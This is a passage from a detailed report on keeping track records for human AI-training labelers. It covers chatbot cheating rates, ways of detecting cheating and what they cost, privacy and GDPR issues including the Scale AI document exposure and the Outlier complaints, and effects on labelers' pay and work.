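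Other researchers used different definitions. A study described by Stanford's business school asked people whether they had ever used AI in their survey work. *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research* (2025) counted anyone who copied or pasted on a page with an open question. *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms* tested for AI agents, programs that can complete a whole survey on their own. The study covered by Retraction Watch looked for text that a human probably hadn't written.

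| What the researchers counted | Where | Rate | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspicious pasting, or an admission | Prolific, 50 people | 8% | Xu and Malkin |
| Suspicious pasting, or an admission | MTurk, 49 people | 84% | Xu and Malkin |
| Having ever used AI for survey work | Prolific, about 800 people | nearly a third | Stanford GSB |
| Any copying or pasting | Prolific, pilot study | 45% | *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution* |
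| Failing tests for AI agents | seven platforms | 6% to 41% | *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding* |
| Probably not human text | 12 companies, about 4,800 responses | under 1% | Retraction Watch |
| Probably not human text | MTurk, 400 responses | about 16% | Retraction Watch |

The 45% is an upper limit, since people copy and paste for many reasons. The 6% to 41% figures are harder to dismiss, because only 2.4% of people tested in person failed the same tests. The lowest rate comes from a study that Prolific funded, using Prolific's own detection tool. Sean Westwood, a political scientist who had shown that AI could infiltrate surveys, objected that outsiders can't check the tool. The MTurk responses the tool flagged were so poor that the researchers suspected old-fashioned scripts rather than chatbots.

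Xu and Malkin's result is the most troubling for track records. Everyone they recruited had an approval rating above 98%, yet suspected AI use was ten times as common on MTurk as on Prolific. Closely related internet addresses, which may mean that some participants were working together, appeared among 41% of participants on MTurk and none on Prolific. The samples were small, but a gap that large is unlikely to be luck. Evidently a 98% rating on one marketplace can mean something very different from the same rating on another.

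Nobody appears to have published a comparable rate for people doing RLHF. A registered trial, *Measuring Economic Determinants of AI Use in Online Data Markets* (Kuruvila, Naidu and Song, 2026), should help. It tests how pay, bonuses and penalties affect AI use among about 3,000 participants, includes data labeling, and runs until December 31, 2026.

### What changes when the record lasts

The longer a score lasts, the more it is worth faking. Suppose a high score brings a labeler an extra $100 of work per project, and a well-rated account costs $300. Someone who buys the account loses $200 if scores expire after each project, but gains $900 if they last for 12 projects. *Harvesting Ratings* models a similar temptation in ordinary markets, where newcomers with poor products may charge low prices at first, collect good ratings and profit from them later. A labeler could likewise work carefully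 for a month and then put in less effort.

Getting caught also has worse consequences with a lasting record, if the vendor keeps confirmed cheating on file. With a 10% chance of discovery on each project, only 28% of cheaters would get through all 12 projects undetected. But the record deters people only if the vendor verifies identities.

Long records can also reveal patterns of cheating too faint to see in a single project. According to Cox, guidance for reviewers of OpenAI contractors' work tells them not to use AI detectors, which it calls unreliable, and to "judge the overall pattern, not one clue." Suppose 8% of labelers use a chatbot, and a stock phrase appears in 30% of their answers and 10% of other labelers' answers. If a labeler uses the phrase in 6 of 20 answers, the probability that they use a chatbot rises from 8% to 65%. If they do the same on three projects, the probability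 reaches 99.9%.

That calculation treats each appearance of the phrase as separate evidence. An honest labeler who simply likes the phrase would use it on every project, and a long record would make a false accusation look proven. Managers should therefore look for several unrelated clues and check that each one really is a clue. The guidance Cox saw lists very fast work as a warning sign, and in Velutharambath and colleagues' survey, 64% of the researchers who had noticed AI use relied on speed. In Xu and Malkin's data, however, the typical suspected AI user took about ten minutes and everyone else about six, though the difference wasn't statistically significant.

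### What the defenses cost

Memorized answers don't help labelers on fresh gold items. On a test of 20 new items with a pass mark of 16, the labeler in the earlier example, who is really right 60% of the time, would fail about 95% of the time. About 4% of honest labelers who are right 90% of the time would also fail.

The cost of test items per labeler depends on how many people see each one. If an item costs $10 to write and 100 labelers share a set of 20, the cost is $2 per labeler, compared with $200 if everyone gets a different set. A cheaper alternative to separate sets is to draw items at random from a large bank and retire any that people suddenly start getting right more often. CloudResearch uses a large library of test questions so that participants don't see the same ones twice. Labelers can still ask a chatbot for the answers under any of these methods.

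Some methods compare labelers' answers with one another instead of with known answers. *Evaluating LLM-Contaminated Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (2025) finds that this can catch simple forms of cheating. Catching labelers who look at an item properly and then decide to cheat may require substantial checking against known answers.

In **blind re-grading**, a reviewer checks some of a labeler's ordinary work without knowing who did it or what grade it got before. Labelers can't prepare for it because any task might be checked. It should catch labelers who have memorized the gold answers, work that gets worse after an account changes hands, and sabotage. If checking an item costs three times as much as labeling it, re-grading 5% of the work adds 15% to the labeling bill.

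Reviewers will miss some AI use. In Xu and Malkin's study, two researchers judged whether answers came from AI, and accepted 11 participants whose pasting or own admission suggested they had used it. Hiding reviewers' names may not stop scores from inflating, since the employers in Filippas and colleagues' study became more lenient even when workers couldn't trace the scores. Asking reviewers which of two pieces of work is better might help, because there is no top mark for scores to drift toward.

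Expiring scores limit how long past accuracy can hide a decline in a labeler's work. Suppose a labeler gets 950 of 1,000 checked answers right and then falls to 60% accuracy. A lifetime score takes 400 more checked answers to drop to 85%, while a score based on the latest 200 takes about 57. The marketplace that Filippas and colleagues studied displayed a score for the last six months more prominently than the lifetime one, presumably for this reason.

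Limiting a record to the latest 200 tasks discards older evidence. If only one task in ten is a gold item, those 200 tasks contain 20 gold items, too few to judge someone precisely. Confirmed fraud could stay on file for longer.

**Hiding scores from clients** can keep the scores honest, as the private ratings were until the marketplace published them. But clients then have to trust the vendor's choice of labelers, and labelers can't easily challenge a score they never see. The scores may also stop being honest if clients learn that the vendor uses them to withhold work. CloudResearch's exclusion lists somewhat reduce the pressure to inflate scores, because an excluded worker still gets paid for finished work.

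Restrictions on AI use range from requests to technical barriers. When Xu and Malkin asked people on Prolific not to use AI, they suspected none of the 50 participants of doing so, compared with four of 50 without the request. That difference could be chance, but asking takes little effort. On MTurk, they blocked copy and paste. Suspected AI use was 84% without the block and at least 28% with it, but 29% of participants with the block gave useless answers, such as "traffic jam" in reply to a question about data policies.

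Detection software is another option. By Prolific's own figures, its tool for spotting AI-written answers is right 98.7% of the time when it flags one and has a false positive rate of 0.6%. Xu and Malkin recommend recording keystrokes, which catches pasting but requires monitoring people closely as they work. Neither method can catch a labeler who reads a chatbot's answer on another screen and clicks the same one. Many RLHF tasks need only a click, so these tools protect written explanations much better than they protect the preferences themselves.

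## Holding the records lawfully and securely

Most defenses against cheating require the vendor to collect more data about each labeler. Identity checks produce face scans, keystroke recording shows how a person works, and long-term records preserve thousands of a person's judgments. Vendors have a reason to collect this data, since AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers* describes a black market in European accounts for AI training work. But the data can harm the labeler if it leaks or if someone uses it for another purpose.

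### What a record reveals besides skill

A task log usually includes the time of each answer. Over several months, those times can show when a labeler sleeps and whether they also have a day job. Someone who always stops work on Friday evening may be observing a religious day of rest, and a sudden drop in hours may mean illness.

A long record of answers can reveal a labeler's politics, even if each answer is only weakly linked to them. Suppose there are two political groups of equal size, and on a set of comparisons one group chooses the first reply 55% of the time and the other 45%. A guess at a labeler's group based on one answer would be right 55% of the time. With 200 answers it would be right about 92% of the time, and with 1,000 answers about 99.9%. Real people vary within each group, so accuracy would level off sooner than this.

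A summary score contains much less of this information than the answers behind it, but it can still reveal some. If most labelers in a pool lean one way on abortion, a low agreement score on prompts about it suggests that a labeler leans the other way.

### Why removing names may not be enough

A long list of judgments can identify a person even after a vendor replaces each name with a random ID. Netflix had released film ratings from almost 500,000 subscribers without their names. In *Robust De-anonymization of Large Sparse Datasets* (2008), Arvind Narayanan and Vitaly Shmatikov showed that eight ratings with approximate dates would single out 99% of these subscribers, even if two of the eight were wrong. By comparing the data with public reviews on the film site IMDb, they identified two people's records, which contained clues to their politics.

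A labeling record is a long series of dated judgments. In principle, 20 yes-or-no answers can single out one person among a million if each question splits people evenly, since there are 2²⁰, or about 1,049,000, possible combinations. Identifying real labelers would take more answers, because many items get nearly the same answer from everyone and people don't always repeat their own answers. Anyone trying to identify a labeler also needs another source to match against, such as the labeler's forum posts about prompts they worked on, or a second dataset that uses the same ID.

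Labelers' IDs have also exposed them directly. In *Mechanical Turk is Not Anonymous* (2013), Matthew Lease and colleagues reported that a worker's ID on MTurk was also the ID of that person's Amazon account. Searching the web for that ID could lead to the worker's public profile, including product reviews, wish lists and sometimes a name or photograph. Researchers had published datasets containing these IDs, believing the IDs were anonymous.

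The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, treats data stored under an ID instead of a name as personal data for anyone who can link it back to the person. In *EDPS v SRB* (2025), the EU's top court ruled that the same data may not be personal for a recipient who has no reasonable way to make that link. A developer that receives only random IDs might have few duties toward the labelers, while the vendor, which holds the key matching IDs to names, has all of them. The developer would have more duties if it could identify people from their answers.

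### The Scale AI exposure

Vendors' records can also leak with the names still attached. In June 2025, Business Insider reported that Scale AI had been running projects for customers such as Meta, Google and xAI through Google Docs that anyone with the link could open and, in some cases, edit. Its reporters viewed thousands of pages in 85 documents, several of them marked "confidential".

Some of the files were spreadsheets of labelers' names and private email addresses. One, titled "Good and Bad Folks", sorted dozens of people into those who did high-quality work and those suspected of cheating. Another listed nearly 1,000 people whom Scale had mistakenly banned. Other documents showed individuals' earnings and included notes on their pay disputes.

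Scale said that it was investigating and had stopped users from sharing documents publicly from systems it managed. The reporting gave no sign that anyone had hacked the company or misused the lists. But someone on the "bad" side could have lost work elsewhere because of an unproven suspicion, with no way of knowing why. Anyone who wanted to influence a model, or buy a trusted account, could have used the "good" side to find labelers to approach.

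Of these files, the list of mistaken bans is the most informative about the records themselves. It shows that Scale banned hundreds of people by mistake, but it doesn't give an error rate, because nobody outside Scale knows how many bans it had issued in total. A vendor that copies a ban into several spreadsheets has to correct every copy if the ban was a mistake.

These were working files that managers made to decide whom to keep. A secure central database wouldn't have prevented the leak if managers had still found it easier to paste names into a shared document.

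### The complaints against Outlier

On October 27, 2026, noyb filed five complaints about Scale AI's treatment of people on Outlier, each on behalf of one worker. Rijo (2026), in *Scale AI faces 5 GDPR complaints over tracking of Outlier AI trainers*, reports that two went to the Austrian data protection authority and one each to the French, Italian and Dutch authorities. Scale has no main office in the EU, so no single authority takes the lead, and the four could reach different conclusions about similar facts.

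The complaints concern tracking, face scans and unanswered requests for data. A recording of one Dutch worker's network traffic from May 22, 2026 showed connections to seven tracking services, including LinkedIn and Google, according to EconoTimes' *noyb Files Five EU Privacy Complaints Over Scale AI's Outlier Platform* (2026). The French complaint alleges that one of these, Fullstory, logged cursor movements and typing. Bot Mutiny's *Noyb Files Five Complaints Against Scale AI* (2026), which summarizes a Reuters report, puts the number of trackers at up to 19 and says the recorded activity could be rebuilt into a video of a work session. Workers also had to send identity documents and video of their faces to the company Persona, which the complaints say repeated these checks without explanation.

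Traffic recordings are good evidence that a worker's browser contacted a company, but weaker evidence of a violation, because they don't show what the worker had agreed to or what the company did with the data.

The complaints draw on research by DiPLab, a group that studies online platform work, and Reversing.Works, a collective that does technical investigations for labor groups. *Sfruttati e sorvegliati* (Carrer, 2026) describes their report of October 15, 2026, which used 35 interviews and identified 16 pieces of tracking software. According to the report, an automated system used data on workers' performance and behavior to assign tasks. If that is right, Outlier was keeping track records and using them to select people. But interviews can't establish how such a system weighs the data, since the workers can't see inside it.

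According to the complaints, Outlier never replied to four of the workers, who had requested their data at various times from December 2025 to May 2026. This allegation should be the easiest for a regulator to check, because it depends mostly on dated messages. noyb has asked the authorities to examine how Outlier assigns tasks and to consider fines.

Scale called the allegations "unfounded and inaccurate". It said it disclosed its practices, that these practices required contributors' consent, and that it used the tools to verify identity, prevent fraud, protect confidential projects and pay people accurately. *The people training AI say they're being surveilled* (Popular AI, 2026) also reports that Scale denied selling contributors' data or using it to train customers' models.

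Scale emphasizes consent, but according to Popular AI's account of its August 19, 2026 notice on screen monitoring, the company relies on its legitimate interests, not on consent as the GDPR defines it. People can refuse monitoring and stay on Outlier, but they can't do paid sessions on projects that require it.

On those projects, Outlier captures the screen about once a minute and sometimes records video. The images can include other browser tabs and private notifications. Scale deletes ordinary captures after seven days unless it selects them for an investigation, and it may keep video for 90 days, with some exceptions. The consequences can last longer than the recordings. Scale can suspend an account or withhold payment because of an automated detection, in severe cases after a single capture.

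No regulator had publicly ruled on the complaints by early December 2026. The Progressive Post, a European political magazine, has called enforcement the "weak link" in applying the GDPR to software that manages workers, so a decision could take a long time.

### A labeler's score under the GDPR

Outlier says it has experts in 52 countries, so its records are subject to many different laws. The GDPR is a useful test because it protects freelancers as well as employees and can apply to a foreign company that monitors people in the EU. Suppose a labeler in Vienna gets 85 of 100 gold items right on a medical project, and the vendor wants to use the score to staff later projects.

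The vendor needs a legal basis for keeping the score. Consent must be freely given, which is doubtful if labelers lose work by refusing. A contract can justify checking the work done under it, but a score for next year's jobs is hardly necessary for last year's contract. The remaining basis is legitimate interests, which Scale AI's *Privacy Policy* (2025) also gives for using people's activity to suggest tasks to them. Scale describes part of its interest as ensuring that customers get "the most qualified individuals".

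To rely on legitimate interests, a vendor must have a real interest, need the data to serve it, and show that the labeler's rights don't outweigh it. The need for a track record can be challenged because a short, fresh test can predict later work better. A vendor with a few large projects may therefore struggle to show that it needs lasting scores, while one with many short projects has a better case. If the labeler objects, the vendor must stop processing the data unless it has compelling reasons to continue.

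Stricter rules apply to face scans that identify someone and to data that reveal political opinions. A legitimate interest isn't enough for these, and the vendor will usually need explicit consent. Scale's policy lists only legitimate interests as the basis for its identity checks, though Scale may ask for consent separately when it runs them. The EU's top court ruled in 2022 that data can count as sensitive if they reveal a sensitive fact indirectly, so a vendor that worked out labelers' politics from their answers would probably need explicit consent. It is less clear whether the stricter rules apply to a vendor that merely holds answers from which politics could be inferred.

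Reusing the score on another project raises the issue of **purpose limitation**. A company may use data for a new purpose only if that purpose is compatible with the original one, the person consents, or a law allows it. Compatibility depends partly on how closely the purposes are linked, what the person would expect, and how the new use could affect them. The vendor could fairly easily defend using the Vienna score to staff another medical project if it announced this at the start. Excluding the labeler from a project on political speech because of that score would be much harder to defend, and it makes little statistical sense.

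Scale's policies show how the uses of personal information can expand. In the July 2024 version of Outlier's *Privacy Policy* (2023), the company said it might share personal information with customers to show that it had confirmed someone's identity, and might share the content of their tasks. By September 2025, Scale's policy also let it share people's skills, qualifications and information from their activity to match them with projects. Announcing this additional sharing in a new policy doesn't automatically make it lawful for data Scale collected under the old one.

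The GDPR sets no fixed retention period, but it requires the vendor to delete personal data that the vendor no longer needs. It is hard to argue that a vendor still needs a score that no longer predicts anything. Scale keeps face measurements for up to two years after a person last uses its services. In its policy, Scale gives no period for most other data, including activity data, and says only that it will keep them as long as necessary for its purposes.

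The labeler has a right to a copy of the score and to know who received it. The vendor can protect its gold items by reporting results without revealing the accepted answers. It normally has one month to respond to a request, or up to three if the request is complex. The longest possible deadline for the four Outlier requests would have passed by the end of August 2026, even if the last one arrived on May 31. If a decision is fully automated, the vendor must also explain how it used the data to reach the result. The EU's top court held in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) that trade secrets don't automatically excuse a company from giving this explanation, and that a court or regulator may have to weigh them against the person's right of access.

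In *Nowak* (2017), a case about an accountancy exam, the same court ruled that a candidate's answers and the examiner's comments were the candidate's personal data, but that the right to correct data didn't let candidates fix wrong answers after the exam. By analogy, a labeler could have a score corrected if the vendor had miscounted or mixed up two accounts. A labeler who thinks the accepted answer to a gold item is wrong has a weaker claim under this rule, so a fair system would need a separate appeal process for such disputes. Accuracy also applies to how the vendor presents a score. Reporting "85 of 100 on medical items in 2026" as "85% quality" would overstate what the vendor knows.

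The right to take data to another company is limited. It covers data the labeler provided, which regulators interpret to include observed activity, but not scores a company has calculated from that data. It also applies only when the company relies on consent or a contract, so a vendor that relies on legitimate interests could refuse to export the Vienna score. However, the EU's newer directive on platform work extends portability to ratings.

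The GDPR restricts decisions that software makes alone when they significantly affect someone. If a cut-off automatically hides all paid tasks from a person who lives on that income, the restriction very likely applies. The vendor could then use the cut-off only if the labeler explicitly consented, a specific law allowed it, or it was necessary for a contract. If the vendor relied on consent or a contract, it would also have to let the labeler contest the result and have a human review it. That person needs real influence over the result. In 2023, a Dutch appeals court found that human involvement in Uber's deactivation of several drivers had been little more than symbolic. The same would be true of a manager who approves a list of 500 bans in a minute.

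### When the vendor scores and the developer selects

The GDPR places most duties on the controller, who decides why and how to use personal data. A processor handles the data on the controller's behalf. Scale names itself as the controller for its labeling platforms, but a customer can also become a controller.

| Arrangement | Who is responsible |
|---|---|
| The vendor designs the score and uses it to staff projects | The vendor, as controller |
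| The developer designs the score and the vendor only follows instructions | Mainly the developer, as controller, with some duties for the vendor as processor |
| They design the score and the cut-off together | Both, as joint controllers |
| The vendor sends its scores to the developer, which chooses people | Each for its own use of the scores |

Reusing a score on a new project can change who is responsible for it. If a vendor scores people on one developer's instructions and then uses the scores to staff another developer's project, it is acting for its own purposes, so the law treats it as a controller for the new use. The vendor has probably also broken its contract with the first developer if that contract didn't allow the reuse.

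Under joint control, a labeler can exercise their rights against either company. In the last arrangement in the table, each company may blame the other. The vendor may say it only supplied a number, and the developer may say it doesn't know how the vendor calculated it. The EU's top court dealt with a similar problem in *SCHUFA* (2023), a case about a German credit-scoring agency. It held that producing the score could itself be an automated decision if a lender relied heavily on it when deciding whether to sign a contract. A vendor whose scores effectively determine whom developers accept could also be making automated decisions.

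Before a project starts, the developer and the vendor should write down who sets the cut-off, who answers a labeler's questions and who corrects a score everywhere it has been sent. A developer that wants fewer duties can ask the vendor to supply people who meet a stated standard, without sharing their individual scores. It would then have to trust the vendor's selection or check it with its own gold items.

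### China's requirements for labelers

Under China's rules, by contrast, AI companies are expected to check labelers' competence. The main regulation, the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services* (2023), covers services offered to the public in China. It requires companies that use human labelers to write clear rules, assess label quality, check samples for accuracy and give labelers any necessary training. It doesn't explicitly require companies to test each labeler.

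Under *Basic Security Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Service* (2024), from China's national cybersecurity standards committee, providers should assess labelers, qualify those who pass, and retrain and reassess them regularly. Providers should also be able to suspend or withdraw a qualification. The same person may not both label and review within one task. At least one reviewer must approve every label made for safety purposes.

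This document is a technical standard, not a law, but providers use it for the security assessments they submit when registering a service. National standards on the same subjects, including one on the security of data labeling, took effect on November 1, 2025, and are also formally voluntary.

A provider following the 2024 requirements has to keep some record of each labeler, because it can't withdraw a qualification without knowing who holds one. The record could contain only an ID, the type of work, the date of the last test and whether the person passed. The requirements don't call for a lasting accuracy score or a ranking of everyone who passed, and frequent retesting would fit them at least as well as a long track record.

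### A minimal record

A vendor that wants some of the benefits of a track record could keep only the following records. The retention periods are suggestions, since neither the GDPR nor the research on carry-over gives an exact number.

| What the vendor keeps | Who can see it | When it expires |
|---|---|---|
| Gold items answered and answered correctly, by type of work and quarter | Staffing managers, under a random ID | After 12 months |
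| Confirmed serious faults, with the evidence and the result of any appeal | A few trained reviewers, under the same ID | After 3 years |
| The key linking the ID to a name and account | A separate identity team | With the last entry, unless the person still has an account |

Labelers could see their own entries, apart from the accepted answers to gold items. Clients would learn only that someone had qualified for their project. Each client would get a different ID for the same person, so two clients couldn't combine their files. Payment and tax records would stay in a separate system for as long as the law requires.

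The vendor wouldn't carry over answers, hours, keystrokes, screen captures or agreement scores on contested questions. A developer could still keep the answers for training under project-specific IDs. It could use the IDs to estimate confusion matrices and weight labelers' votes, then delete the link to individuals. The vendor should keep results on individual gold items for perhaps 90 days so that it can correct scores if an item turns out to be faulty, which it couldn't do from totals alone.

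Managers also need a convenient way to use the record without exporting it. The system could show them a list of eligible IDs, send the invitations itself and log everyone who looks up an entry. If the score table leaked, a typical row would show a random ID, "medical" and "22 of 25". That is still personal data when the vendor holds it, but leaking it is much less dangerous than leaking the names and email addresses of people rated as bad.

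Letting scores expire after a year reduces accuracy somewhat. Suppose labelers answer 100 gold items of one kind each year, their ability doesn't change, and a three-year record predicts the next project with an $r$ of 0.6. The formula used earlier for fresh tests would then give a one-year record an $r$ of about 0.55. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy a manager gains by choosing the top 20% of labelers.

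| Record | No fresh test | 20-item fresh test |
|---|---|---|
| Three years | 5.0 | 6.3 |
| One year | 4.7 | 6.1 |
| None | 0 | 5.4 |

The loss is small, and it would be even smaller if people's ability changed over time, because the old scores would then be less relevant. Discarding the answers has another drawback, which this table doesn't show. The vendor could no longer search across several projects for the faint patterns that may reveal chatbot use, or notice that someone's written explanations had become interchangeable. It would have to catch these problems within each project.

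Expiry matters most for rare faults. The labeler in the earlier example approves a plainly dangerous reply once in every 500 tasks. If reviewers check 200 of that person's tasks a year, the chance that the log contains at least two such mistakes is about 6% when entries expire after one year, 34% after three and 59% after five. Fault log entries therefore need to be kept longer than scores. A vendor that checked 600 tasks a year could have the same 34% chance with entries that expire after one year.

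## What the records do to labelers' work and pay

A good record can bring steady work to someone without a degree or contacts. But a fault that stays on file for three years can keep a labeler out of work for that long, even if the vendor made a mistake, and many labelers have little money to fall back on. The Communications Workers of America's *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine* draws on a survey of 160 data workers in the United States and 15 interviews. Median pay was $15 an hour and the median week had 29 paid hours, which comes to $22,620 a year. In the survey, 86% worried about meeting their financial responsibilities and 25% relied on public assistance. These percentages are only a rough guide, because the sample is small and both the union and its survey partner, the advocacy group TechEquity, want better conditions for these workers.

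### What a good record is worth

The best evidence that records help workers comes from an experiment on oDesk, described in *Inefficient Hiring in Entry-Level Labor Markets* (Pallais, 2013). Pallais invited low-wage data-entry workers to apply for a ten-hour job copying census records into a spreadsheet. Of the 3,767 who applied and asked for $3 an hour or less, she hired 952 at random. Each got a public rating from one to five, based on measured performance and adjusted to match the usual spread of ratings on the site. Half also got a vague comment of the kind employers usually left. Workers in the other half who were rated four or higher got a comment on their speed, accuracy, punctuality and ability to follow directions.

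Getting the job roughly tripled inexperienced workers' earnings over the next two months. The detailed comments raised earnings further on average but hurt people who had performed poorly.

The rating apparently helped more than the practice or the fact of being hired. As soon as a job began, other employers could see that the person had been hired, but the person's prospects didn't improve until the rating appeared, and then they improved immediately. oDesk offered about 300 skills tests at the time, so ratings helped even where people could already show test results.

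Employers would learn less from a rating for judging contested chatbot replies than from one for data entry, which is easy to score. Ethics rules also prevented Pallais from writing detailed comments about the 17% of workers rated below four, so she never publicly described really bad work in detail. Most importantly, any employer on oDesk could see these ratings, while a private file at a labeling vendor can help someone get work only through that vendor.

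A good record can also spare skilled people from repeated unpaid tests. If a labeler applies to 60 projects a year and each has a one-hour unpaid test, that time is worth $900 at $15 an hour, or 4% of the survey's median annual earnings. With three-hour tests, the figure is $2,700, or 12%. This is a serious cost, but a vendor can remove it by paying applicants for their time. The earlier estimate that testing adds 5% to the cost of a large project already included this pay.

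Records may also shift work between labelers without creating more of it. In the union's survey, 66% of workers spent at least three hours a week waiting for tasks, and only 30% said they were paid for that time. If a vendor gives its best-rated labelers priority, they will wait less and everyone else will wait more. Pallais found that total employment rose and average wages fell in the oDesk job categories most affected by the experiment, so the newcomers didn't simply take other people's jobs. But oDesk's employers could respond to better information by hiring more people, whereas a developer that needs 50,000 comparisons may buy that many however good the records are.

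### Getting a first score

Newcomers have trouble getting a first score because managers prefer people they already know something about. Newcomers could offer to work for less, but *Beliefs, Reputation, and Barriers to Entry in Online Labor Markets* (Ahmed, Tirmazee and Wu, 2025) reports that few do. Its survey suggests that this is because they think employers will take a low price as a sign of poor work, and because they are unsure of their own abilities. Where the vendor sets the pay, a labeler can't offer a discount.

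Pallais explains why employers try too few newcomers. The first employer pays to find out how good a worker is, but if the result is public, the worker gets most of the benefit in higher pay. Suppose trying a newcomer costs a vendor an extra $50 in checking and spoiled work, one newcomer in five turns out to be excellent, and an excellent labeler is worth an extra $100 on each later project.

If the vendor keeps a private record and uses the excellent labelers on five later projects, the average trial brings in 0.2 × 5 × $100 = $100, so the trial is worth its cost. Without a record, the vendor can't find those labelers again and loses $50 per trial. With a public record, rivals will bid for them, and the $100 will mostly go to the labelers. Labelers who get a trial are then better off, but the vendor has little reason to offer one.

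This result makes it hard to let labelers take their records elsewhere and still give newcomers a chance. One compromise is to make the record portable after the labeler has done three more projects following the trial. The vendor would then make $60 from a trial that costs $50.

A simpler solution is to reserve some work for people without records. In the earlier example where strong carry-over raised accuracy by five points, giving 10% of tasks to unselected newcomers would reduce that gain by half a point. The vendor could also use their work to check whether its selected labelers are still better than the rest of the pool.

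### Records that labelers can't move

Labelers who can't take their records with them start again as newcomers whenever they change vendors. Suppose a labeler earns $15 an hour with a good record but could earn only $12 elsewhere without one. The vendor could cut the labeler's pay almost to $12 before the labeler would earn more by leaving. Economists call this lock-in. The MTurk workers who lost their ratings when the site closed also had to start again without a record, but they didn't have the option of staying.

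In *The duality of reputation portability*, Tran Nhat, Thäter and Teubner (2024) tested whether clients would value ratings imported from another site. In an online experiment, 239 participants chose among four freelancers who differed in how many ratings they had earned on the site and how many they had imported. Participants favored freelancers with more imported ratings, but these had only about 35% as much effect as ratings earned on the site.

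Portable ratings would weaken lock-in without ending it. They could also put newcomers at a disadvantage. Tran Nhat and colleagues combined their results with market data and concluded that already successful workers would gain the most. A labeler with thousands of good ratings could start near the top of every new marketplace, so newcomers there would have to compete with workers established elsewhere as well as local favorites.

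The participants were judging freelancers in an experiment, and a vendor staffing a labeling project would probably be more cautious about a rival's scores, since it can't tell whether the gold items had leaked or who did the work. Tran Nhat and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment in which imported ratings increased trust only if they came from the same type of job and the person had no ratings on the new site. A portable record should therefore list the type of work, the date and the number of items, so that another vendor can combine it with a short test.

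### Scores that measure working conditions

A labeler's score also depends on how the vendor runs the project. In the union's survey, 87% said they regularly received tasks they had too little training for. More than half of those with a target time per task felt it was often too short to do the task accurately.

Suppose Project A allows three minutes per item and its labelers average 78%, while Project B allows six minutes and its labelers average 88%. Dana scores 82% on A and Eli scores 86% on B. A cut-off of 85% on the next project would admit Eli and exclude Dana, although Dana was four points above her project's average and Eli was two points below his. Recording how far each labeler is from the project average would correct this if the two projects had similar labelers.

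The union's report lists unclear evaluation metrics and loss of access to work among labelers' problems. These two problems make each other worse. Mercor advertises that it can replace weak performers within hours to days, and a labeler who doesn't know what a project measures has little chance of improving in that time. The report also says that workers must be able to organize without fear of violating restrictive non-disclosure agreements. Such agreements may discourage labelers from showing anyone the instructions that would prove a low score was unfair.

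Fear of a bad record can change how people work. In *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (2026), Lena Simet and Anna Bacciarelli of Human Rights Watch describe research in a dozen countries in which platform drivers accepted unsafe rides because refusing could lower their ratings. Simet and Bacciarelli also cite a 2020 ruling by a Bologna court that Deliveroo had unlawfully reduced couriers' access to shifts when they missed work, even if they were sick or on strike. A vendor that records abandoned tasks or missed hours could likewise end up giving less work to labelers who were sick or on strike.

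In alignment work, fear of a low score can distort the labels. Suppose a labeler thinks a reply is dangerous but expects 70% of other labelers to call it safe. If the vendor scores agreement, the honest answer will probably lower the labeler's score. An honest labeler may accept that when the score affects only one project, but answering "safe" becomes much more tempting when it affects a year of work. A track record based on agreement can therefore suppress unusual judgments even if the vendor never excludes anyone for them.

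### False accusations

Suppose 5% of 1,000 labelers cheat, and a detector flags 90% of the cheats and 5% of the honest labelers. It flags 45 of the 50 cheats and about 48 of the 950 honest labelers. Slightly more than half of the people it flags are honest, even though it classifies about 95% of all labelers correctly, because honest labelers outnumber cheats 19 to 1.

At the lower false positive rate of 0.6% that Prolific publishes for its own tool, the detector would flag only about six honest people. But labelers go through many checks. If an honest labeler has a 5% chance of being falsely flagged on each project, and the errors are unrelated, the chance of at least one false flag in 12 projects is 46%.

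When records are shared, one such error can exclude a labeler everywhere. Suppose all 1,000 people work for the same three clients of one vendor, and each client checks them separately. The 50 cheats hold 150 jobs and the honest labelers hold 2,850. The table compares three ways of using the flags.

| Rule | Cheats' jobs ended | Honest people's jobs ended |
|---|---|---|
| Each client acts only on its own flag | 135 | 143 |
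| One flag ends all three jobs | 150 | 406 |
| Two flags end all three jobs | 146 | 21 |

Ending all three jobs after one flag removes 15 more of the cheats' jobs than separate decisions do, but also 264 more of honest people's. Requiring two flags removes more of the cheats' jobs than separate decisions do, and far fewer of honest people's. Compared with acting on one flag, it leaves cheats with four more jobs and honest people with 385 more. This is a good argument for sharing evidence between projects, as CloudResearch did when it looked for workers whom several researchers had flagged.

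The two-flag rule works only if the checks make different mistakes. If all three clients use the same detector and an honest person's writing style triggers it every time, the second flag adds no information. In the extreme case, where the detector always gives the same result for a given person, cheats lose 135 jobs and honest people lose 143 under all three rules. The record should show what evidence led to each flag, because the next manager could easily mistake a bare "suspected of cheating" for independent confirmation.

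These error rates are invented, but wrongful exclusions do happen. Scale AI's exposed files included a list of nearly 1,000 people it had banned by mistake. Simet and Bacciarelli report a Human Rights Watch survey of platform workers in Texas, in which nearly a third said an algorithm had deactivated them at least once. Nearly half of those workers, or roughly one in seven of everyone surveyed, were later cleared of wrongdoing. Labelers do different work under different rules, so their rate could be higher or lower.

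### Ratings of employers

Labelers can benefit from records about the people who hire them. On MTurk, clients could keep a worker's submission and refuse to pay for it, and the worker could not appeal. Many workers protected themselves by checking Turkopticon, a separate site where workers rated clients.

Benson, Sojourner and Umyarov (2018) created 36 client accounts for *Can Reputation Discipline the Gig Economy?* and gave each 8 to 12 good ratings, 8 to 12 bad ratings, or none. Accounts with good ratings recruited workers about 50% faster than those with no ratings and twice as fast as those with very bad ones.

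They also checked whether the ratings, which were voluntary and unverified, were accurate. One research assistant picked tasks from clients with good, bad or no ratings, and a second did the tasks without knowing the ratings. All three kinds of client advertised similar pay, but the second assistant's effective wage was 40% higher with well-rated clients than with badly rated ones, because the well-rated clients' tasks took less time and those clients were less likely to reject the work.

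When Turkopticon's servers crashed, clients with good ratings lost workers if they were little known and gained workers if they were well known. Ratings seem to matter most for people who aren't yet known, as they did for newcomers on oDesk.

This is harder to apply to AI labeling, where a vendor often stands between labelers and clients and may not let labelers choose among many projects. But labelers can choose between vendors. A vendor could publish the share of submitted work it pays for, the number of accounts it suspends, and the share of suspensions it reverses. These figures would give labelers some evidence about the vendor's error rate.

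### The European rules

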